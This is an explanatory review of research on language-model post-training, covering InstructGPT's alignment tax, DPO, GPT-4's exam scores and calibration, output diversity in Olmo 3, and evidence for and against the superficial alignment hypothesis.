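| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
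| RTE (inference) | 58.5 | 54.5 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Without a remedy, the largest model lost about 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. To address this, the team kept training on some of GPT-3's original pretraining text during reinforcement learning, with eight passages for every answer the model wrote. This adds a third term to the objective, γ times the average log-probability of the pretraining text, with γ set to 27.8. Because of this term, the ideal solution derived above does not exactly describe the released InstructGPT.

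The extra text prevented most of the losses without much effect on raters' preferences. With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and beat it on HellaSwag, but still trailed on DROP and translation. Some losses were larger without examples, as on DROP, where GPT-3 scored 27.5 and InstructGPT 15.2.

A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did not work as well. When the team raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not recover, and the reward fell significantly. Keeping a model close to its starting point on customers' prompts evidently does not preserve everything it can do on other kinds of text.

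These results do not show whether the model lost the ability to do the tasks or kept it but stopped using it in response to those prompts. Mixing in pretraining text throughout training can prevent either problem, so its success does not distinguish between them.

### Converting the gain into compute

A win rate is hard to compare with a reading score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model took *C* operations to train, and a technique such as fine-tuning then raises its score. If reaching the higher score through more pretraining alone would take *C*′ operations in total, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much on that test as five times the training compute.

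Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. If a small model with a technique beats a larger one without it, the ratio of their training compute gives a lower bound on the gain from the technique. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to parameter count, and the 175-billion-parameter model took about 130 times as much compute as the 1.3-billion-parameter one.

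| What the test measures | Compute-equivalent gain of InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Raters' preferences on customers' prompts | more than 3,900 |
| TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests | more than 130 |
| Many other language benchmarks | little or none |

The figure of 3,900 comes from multiplying two estimates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than making the model 30 times larger would, and that reinforcement learning then added more than a further 130-fold increase in size would. But they suspect that the combined gain from several techniques is usually much lower than the product of the separate gains. One of their footnotes instead gives 4 × 130 = 520. The direct comparison between the smallest InstructGPT and the largest GPT-3 supports a gain of more than 130, but any larger figure is much less certain.

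Even 130 may be too high as a general measure of the benefit. Under the definition, developers spend the extra compute as efficiently as possible, but OpenAI enlarged GPT-3 without giving the larger versions more text. The largest GPT-3 should have had about fourteen times as much text, by the later Chinchilla estimate. A better-trained large model would have been harder to beat. Davidson and colleagues themselves call the preference figure "overly optimistic", because the reinforcement learning was meant to produce answers that raters prefer.

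The gains of more than 130 on particular benchmarks are also less impressive than they look. As Davidson and colleagues warn, a large compute-equivalent gain can mean that extra compute does little for the score. This seems to apply to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With its usual prompt, GPT-3's share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 19% at 1.3 billion parameters to 25% at 175 billion. The smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 with just 28.5%. The largest InstructGPT reached 69%, a much larger improvement. But with a prompt that also told the model to decline when unsure, the rise was only from 24% to 32%.

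GPT-3 scored almost the same on the two summarisation tests at 6 billion parameters as at 175 billion. The table in Ouyang and colleagues' paper also lists identical scores on both tests for every model. One set is probably a copying error, so the two tests should count as one piece of evidence at most.

By counting tokens, Davidson and colleagues estimate that all this tuning took about 0.31% of GPT-3's training compute, with about 0.14% for the supervised stage and 0.17% for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own figures give a higher but still small share, about 1.8%. The difference is probably due in large part to the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in, which the token count leaves out.

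The gains from tuning varied widely, which is good evidence that it did not work like a hundredfold increase in compute. Most benchmark scores rose when OpenAI made GPT-3 larger, but the smallest InstructGPT scored about the same as the smallest GPT-3 on HellaSwag and SQuADv2, and worse on the other three tests in the first table. The largest GPT-3 was 23 points ahead of it on HellaSwag and 11 points ahead on SQuADv2. Raters still preferred the small model's answers, presumably because it did what they asked and the large one often did not.

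This pattern fits elicitation much better than a broad increase in ability, though it does not rule out some new skills. The largest InstructGPT scored 15 points higher than GPT-3 on RTE, even though GPT-3 had examples in its prompt, and FLAN also did unusually well on natural language inference. The benchmarks also cover few of the writing tasks that customers cared about. A more direct test would be to give GPT-3 many attempts at each customer's prompt, have raters pick the best, and see how often it matched InstructGPT's usual answer.

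### Later versions of the recipe

Training with a separate reward model and PPO is complicated, and a popular alternative does without both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the ideal solution. Its rearranged form, given above, expresses an answer's reward through the ratio between its new and old probabilities, plus a term containing *Z*. *Z* is very expensive to calculate, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. The reward model's loss then becomes a loss for the language model itself:

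L = −log σ(β log(π(*y*₁) / π₀(*y*₁)) − β log(π(*y*₂) / π₀(*y*₂))).

Training on this loss makes the preferred answer *y*₁ more likely, relative to the starting model, and the rejected answer *y*₂ less likely. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes the method as more stable to train.

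The method does not need the model to write new answers during training, so what it can teach depends heavily on where the answers in the dataset came from. In the standard procedure, they come from the starting model, and training mostly shifts probability among answers it could already give. If a stronger model wrote them, training could bring in answers that the weaker model would almost never have produced, as supervised fine-tuning can.

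Developers have also replaced some of the human judgements with a model's. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as closely related work, people only write a rubric, and a language model that has already learned from human feedback compares the answers. No one has to read each pair, but any bias in the judging model can pass into the model it trains.

The basic objective has stayed the same through these changes. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) presents it as the standard form for both human preferences and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. The ideal solution is the same in both cases, and only the source of the reward differs.

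## GPT-4 before and after human feedback: equal exam scores, other changes

InstructGPT's raters judged answers to open-ended requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) instead compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, ranging from university admission tests to sommelier qualifications. The base model averaged 73.7%, almost the same as the tuned model's 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability at exams came mainly from pretraining. The averages also show no sign of an alignment tax like InstructGPT's.

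### Changes on individual exams

The averages hide larger changes on individual exams. Scores rose on 13 and fell on 15.

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry (US school exam) | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +7 |
| SAT mathematics | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
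| Medical self-assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | about −34 |

Most of these exams are short, so a few questions can move a score a long way. If the two models score *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* questions and their mistakes are independent, the standard error of the change is

√((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*).

This is about 9 points for the chemistry olympiad and 6 for SAT mathematics, so chance could explain both changes. By this formula, none of the 28 changes reaches two standard errors. But the formula probably overstates the noise, because both models answered the same questions and would tend to get the same ones wrong. A better test would need the number of questions that only one model got right, which OpenAI did not publish.

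Rerunning an exam can also change the score, because GPT-4 wrote a partly random explanation before choosing each answer. OpenAI tested two versions of the tuned model, one of which could read images. On AP English Literature, which has no images, that version scored 72.7% and the text-only version scored 69.1%, a difference of two questions out of 55.

The average is more reliable than any single exam score. Under the same assumption of independence, its standard error is about 1.5 points, so the results are hard to reconcile with an overall gain or loss of much more than 3 points. Real changes in particular subjects could still have cancelled out.

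### What the exams leave out

OpenAI's prompts made the task easy for a base model to recognise. The example prompt in the report is laid out as an answer key, with five solved and explained problems followed by the new question. The base model only had to continue this pattern, not follow an instruction.

This makes the comparison a good test of whether RLHF added the kind of knowledge or reasoning these exams need, and RLHF apparently added little of either. The comparison provides almost no evidence about essays, long tasks or conversation. OpenAI did not publish a base-model score for the exams' free-response questions, and warned that comparing the two models on them would be uneven because its method probably favoured a model that could follow instructions. GPT-4's best-known result, a bar exam score around the top 10% of test takers, included written answers and came from the tuned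 model.

RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The base model had scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5. A base model may choose a popular error because it is common in the training text, even if the model could also identify the truth. The gain is therefore consistent with elicitation, although the scores alone cannot show that the base model had the right answers.

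### Calibration

The tuned GPT-4 was about as accurate as the base model on exams, but its confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. Confidence here means the probability the model gives to each answer letter, not a confidence it states in words. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. On part of MMLU, this error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training, so the average gap grew from under one percentage point to about seven.

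Other models show the same effect. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors of 14% to 20% for several open models after preference training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. They sampled 50 replies per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but many tuned models were overconfident.

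The likely reason is a difference between the two training objectives. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, gives the first a probability *p*, and the first is correct with frequency *q*. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise a loss whose average is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A model that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time can lower its loss from 0.696 to 0.673 by becoming less confident. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should rarely leave such an easy improvement unused, as long as the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing.

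Reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer maximises *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) instead. If *q* is 60%, this is highest when *p* is 100%, so the model maximises its expected reward by always giving the likelier answer. A penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens this effect but does not remove it.

On this account, supervised fine-tuning should damage calibration less than preference training does. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast after training Qwen3-4B on identical data with different methods. That experiment is a rather artificial test of preference training, because the starting model had already been post-trained and the rejected answer in two datasets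 was an empty string.

As an exception to the pattern, base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, perhaps because they could not predict their final answers in advance. Tests may also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training for high scores rewards guessing.

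A poorly calibrated model has not necessarily lost knowledge. A common repair, temperature scaling, divides the scores of all the options by the same number, which changes the model's confidence but not its top choice. Xiao and colleagues reduced calibration errors to between 2% and 7% with further fine-tuning, but they trained on questions from the relevant subject, so some of the improvement may have come from new learning.

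*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) looked more directly at the difference between what a model represents and what it answers. The study applied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to six base models and their post-trained versions. For statements containing a negation, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training fixed this. This is strong evidence of elicitation, since the base models' internal states already contained the information.

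Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, making their answers worse on average. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model's judgements improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages. So a small amount of training can improve or worsen how a model uses what it represents.

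### Scores at each stage in open models

GPT-4's report gives results only from before and after human feedback, and OpenAI did not disclose the training data or method in detail. Some developers now publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also gives separate scores for each stage.

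Olmo 3 has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before answering. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
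| PopQA (factual recall) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, graded by a model) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

As with GPT-4, the Instruct model scored about the same on MMLU as its base model. The base model averaged about 68% across MMLU's four subject groups, under a different test set-up, and the Instruct model scored 69.1%. DPO doubled the chat score and added two points on MMLU. Reinforcement learning raised scores most in mathematics and programming, but lowered the PopQA score by more than six points. When Ettinger and colleagues reran tests on the same model, scores typically varied by about 0.2 points on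 MMLU and PopQA, 0.5 on AIME and 1.2 on AlpacaEval, so sampling noise does not explain most of the larger changes.

The training history suggests that the rise on AIME from 6.7% to 44.3% reflects an existing skill rather than a new capability. The Instruct model's supervised stage started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint, which already scored 69.6% when it could reason at length. Training on direct answers apparently suppressed much of this skill, and the later stages restored part of it.

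The Think model had most of its mathematical skill by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and its largest gain from reinforcement learning was on IFEval. The effect of a training method therefore depends on the data and on what earlier stages have done.

Olmo 3 is also a poor guide to what human feedback does, because its preference pairs came from models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote many of the preferred answers, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers. The Think model's supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples, mostly with reasoning written by other models, which is enough to teach new skills. InstructGPT's supervised stage used only 13,000 prompts. Olmo 3's developers had also included instructions and reasoning in the last part of pretraining, so the base model had already trained on both before the supervised stage.

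### Loss of variety

The open checkpoints also show where in post-training models lose variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think model had 38% of the base model's variety after supervised fine-tuning, 34% after DPO and 38% after reinforcement learning. The Instruct model had 62%, 39% and 34% after the same stages. On story prompts, the Think model's stories became more alike even though their vocabulary became more varied.

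Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, so losing it is desirable. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the base model was right in 56% of single attempts and the Think model in 93%, yet each solved at least 94% of problems within 16 attempts. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. About 60% of the loss remained in mathematics and 83% on IFEval, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test.

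Stories have no correct answer, so the trade-off is harder to judge. In sets of sixteen stories, the base model produced the equivalent of about seven distinct ones, and the finished models produced fewer than three. A judging model rated the finished models' stories better more than 97% of the time. The finished models are therefore better for a reader who wants one good story, but many readers who make the same request will get much the same story.

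*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains that one cause is the preference objective itself. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two synonyms and the starting model uses both equally often. The reward gap is log 1.5, or about 0.4. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model uses the preferred word 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence in multiple-choice answers to the same process.

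Raters may add to the loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people favour answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even among equally correct ones. But the Think model lost most of its variety before any preference training, probably because its supervised examples came largely from two models. Supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. The same study found that some models start out more varied than the human text they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

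Most proposed remedies change the training. *Diverse Preference Learning* splits the penalty for moving away from the starting model into two parts, so that a developer can reward variety separately. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) selects good but unusual answers as the preferred examples. Other remedies change only the prompt. In verbalized sampling, which *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a remedy, the user asks for several answers and the probability of each.

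*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better overall than simply asking for many answers. On a set of simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% with the plain request and 94% with verbalized sampling.

These results bear on whether post-training removes variety in a model's answers or hides it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used cannot restore variety alone, but the change they tested was to stop the Think model from reasoning before it answered. They did not ask it for a list. Tuned models that can list most of the possible answers on request have evidently kept them, at least for simple questions, even if the models keep giving the same few when sampled repeatedly with an ordinary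 prompt.

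## LIMA: how little tuning an assistant needs

The supervised stage of tuning can be much smaller than InstructGPT's or Olmo 3's. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total, with no reinforcement learning or preference data. People liked LIMA's answers at least as much as GPT-4's 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later tuning mainly teaches it a format for talking to people.

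### A thousand chosen examples

Most of the examples came from the web. The team took 400 highly rated answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. They added 50 tasks from an existing instruction dataset and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but a uniform style of answer, so they threw out Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person.

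In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answer to each of 300 prompts with another model's answer, and either picked the better one or called a tie.

| Other model | LIMA's answer equal or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with human feedback) | 65% |

These figures include ties, so raters strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. That comparison is better evidence about the effect of tuning than the others, because the commercial models also differed in pretraining.

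Experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, in which ChatGPT graded helpfulness on a six-point scale, supported the same conclusion. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not raise it.

LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single-turn, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the base model with 30 conversations added to the data. The new model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are hardly enough to teach a model to converse, so the base model must already have had most of the ability, though ten conversations is a small test.

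### From the result to the hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues wrote that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (here meaning post-training) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They predicted from this that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

LIMA's results confirm the prediction for chat, but they don't settle whether the hypothesis is true. As with InstructGPT, a small amount of the right data might still teach the model something new. Conversely, a base model might already have a skill but need many examples before it uses that skill reliably.

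The evidence was also narrow. Of 50 test prompts that the team examined closely, 43 had a training example in a related format. On 20 prompts without such an example, LIMA met the requirements 80% of the time, compared with 88% on the original 50. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. More importantly, all these results are judgments of open-ended answers, so they don't show whether 1,000 examples are enough for mathematics or code.

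Safety is another difficulty. The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* raises the suspicion that simple tuning or prompting can't ensure that a model's answers are never harmful or false. A reader replied that the hypothesis doesn't claim to ensure anything. That is fair, but LIMA did give unsafe answers in practice. With 13 training examples about harmful requests, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts and to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

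### A prompt in place of training

If tuning mostly selects a format, a good prompt should do much the same job. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this with a method called URIAL, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request. The prompt describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, then gives three sample exchanges. In one, the user asks for common types of renewable energy, and the assistant opens with a greeting, gives a numbered list and ends with a friendly summary. In another, the user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines and suggests talking to someone.

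GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to 200 risky requests. The table shows the average scores.

| Base model | Request in a simple template | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

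The prompt closed most of the gap for the weakest model and all of it for the other two. According to Lin and colleagues, none of the three base models had trained on instruction data, so the result is fairly good evidence that a base model can act as an assistant when shown how. But some of the scores, such as engagement, reward the style the prompt demonstrates. Results on mathematics and code remained weak compared with those of OpenAI's models, and Lin and colleagues accept that such tasks may still need tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports that URIAL also trailed instruction tuning on MT-Bench, especially with more capable base models, though adding good examples to the prompt narrowed the gap.

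Lin and colleagues also counted how often tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had a tuned model write answers, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and noted where it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. Across 1,000 requests, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly words that expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and they became rarer as the answer went on. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, both models ranked "Chihuahua" first.

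These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model always continues text that the tuned model wrote. If the base model agreed with the tuned model at each position with an independent probability of 77.7%, it would match the first ten tokens only about 8% of the time (0.777¹⁰) when writing on its own. In fact, the disagreements cluster at the start of an answer, where a different opening can change everything that follows.

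The count also gives every token the same weight, whether it is a "However" or a digit that determines whether the answer is right. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) describe a problem about a bakery bill for which the tuned model gave the correct total, $694. Given the tuned model's correct working, the base model predicted 8 as the first digit of the total, which would have made the answer wrong.

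### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with checkable answers. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples of a single task, up to 10,000 or so. The scores followed a power law,

*P* = *a* *D*^(1/*b*),

where *P* is the score in per cent, *D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. The formula gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, which was the whole training set. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. Across the smaller models the multiplier ran from 1.10 on one coding test to 1.59 on GSM8K. No such curve can continue indefinitely, and this one would pass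 100% at about 280,000 examples.

The team had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error to see what was improving. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples. It scored 14.7% on GSM8K, while the same model tuned on 1,000 GSM8K problems scored 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84% of the time and the other model's 0.24% of the time, so a judge whose preferences depend on style can miss a threefold difference in accuracy.

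This disproves the prediction about small datasets, at least for school mathematics. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, because the extra examples might have either taught new reasoning or made existing reasoning more reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues accept that either is possible, and measuring the base model's pass@k would help distinguish the two.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in a 1-billion-parameter model. Minimal supervised tuning on form alone taught the model how to lay out an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

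### Facts from after pretraining

The hypothesis also covers knowledge, which can be tested directly because a base model can't know about events later than its training data. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's cut-off in March 2023. For each they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version they had first tuned to reason in steps, using only older facts. The table gives the percentage of two-step questions each model got right.

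| Model | No new information | After training on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Tuned for reasoning | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Fine-tuning can evidently add facts that a model then uses. The direct questions are less informative because the models had trained on them.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning practice helps a model absorb new knowledge, but their figures only partly support this. Training on the events added 25 points for the base model and 28 for the model with reasoning practice, so most of the second model's lead was there from the start. The practice made a much bigger difference when the event was in the prompt, where the gains were 22 and 44 points. It seems to have improved the model's skill in using information more than in storing it.

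The experiment shows that tuning can add knowledge, but invented details about the events caused many of the remaining errors. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites other evidence that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage makes it hallucinate more. The result is still consistent with the claim by Zhou and colleagues that a model's knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, because a hundred news stories add very little to what a model learns from trillions of tokens.

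### What the last layer can learn

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. A language model's layers turn the text so far, *x*, into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*). A final table of weights, *W*, turns this list into a score for each possible next token, *W f*(*x*). They froze everything in the base model except *W*, and adjusted *W* to match the tuned version's next-token probabilities as closely as possible. They count a change from tuning as superficial if adjusting *W* can capture it, because this adjustment changes how the model picks words but not how it processes the text.

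| Test | Model | Base | Last layer adjusted | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-2-7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-2-13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral-7B | 33% | 64% | 75% |

For the two Llama models together, the adjustment recovered 58% of the gain on GSM8K, 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, and all of the gain in safety. The base models gave replies of the most harmful grade to 66% and 80% of dangerous requests, and the adjusted models gave none. These shares of the gain differ between models, and on Mistral the adjustment recovered only a quarter of the gain on GSM8K.

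Training on LIMA's data led to much worse results on the same safety test. After this training, Llama-2-7B's replies to 84% of the requests were graded as most harmful, up from 66%. Refusing may well be a shallow behaviour, but a model still needs examples of when to refuse.

A variant of the adjustment also worked across models. Chen and colleagues learned it from the 7-billion-parameter pair and applied it to the 13-billion-parameter base model, raising that model's GSM8K score from 6.6% to 16.8%. The smaller model reached only 11.1% with the same adjustment, so it probably had little arithmetic skill to transfer, and the larger model's gain is most likely elicitation.

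The part of the gain that the last layer can't capture is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues attribute it to reasoning and the ability to combine information from different parts of the text. But a base model might already have these abilities and need only a small change in an earlier layer to use them, so a gain that can't be recovered from the last layer isn't necessarily a new capability.

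### The length of the shortest program

Part of the trouble is that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "superficial" have no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity that researchers can at least estimate. They define a task *T* by a range of inputs, the probability of each and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score when it can use the model:

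*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score of *P* with access to θ ≥ δ }.

*C*(*T*, δ) is the length of the shortest program that works without the model. For school mathematics it is presumably enormous, since the program would have to contain everything needed to read English and plan a solution. The hypothesis is then that for many useful tasks, *C*(*T*, δ) is large and *C*(*T*, δ | θ) is small.

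Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, and some contain a small set of extra weights. They compress the text with the model itself, so a token that the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1% takes 6.6. Text that the model gives high probability therefore adds almost nothing to the length.

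A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2% on GSM8K, although none of the base models in the study scored above 29.6% without help. With 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph in a standard image dataset, the model reached 78.4%. About 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU in English-to-French translation. The base models are checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the developers of Olmo 3 mixed in instructions and worked reasoning, so the results don't depend on that later data.

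The same method shows what each stage of training contributes. The best program for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 1.1% on GSM8K when it started from random weights and 67.6% when it started from the pretrained weights. With the pretrained weights, the best score took a program of about 625 kilobytes on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on IFEval. After post-training, programs larger than about one kilobyte scored little better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a high score reachable and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it by several orders of magnitude.

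### Which objections this answers

The new definition answers the objection from Chen and colleagues. On GSM8K, changing only the output layer of Olmo 3 gave a longer and less accurate program than the alternatives. So the last layer's poor results in mathematics are at least partly due to the choice of layer, and they don't show that the task needs much new information.

This version of the hypothesis mostly addresses a different question from the one Raghavendra and colleagues raised. The score δ is now part of the claim, so a task can be superficial at 78% but not at 95%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues agree that saturating GSM8K may take considerably more information, and they decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count. They are honest about this, and their curves are useful, but rising scores can no longer contradict the hypothesis.

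Measuring superficiality by program length doesn't answer the objection about new knowledge. A sentence describing one of the 100 news events takes about 150 bytes, so all of them would fit in about 15 kilobytes even without compression. By program length, teaching a model those events is more superficial than adapting Olmo 3 to school mathematics with 151 kilobytes, even though the events are new to the model. And 151 kilobytes is a fair amount by human standards, enough for about 25,000 words of plain English. If a short program is enough, the model supplied most of what the task needs, but the program may still have taught it something new.

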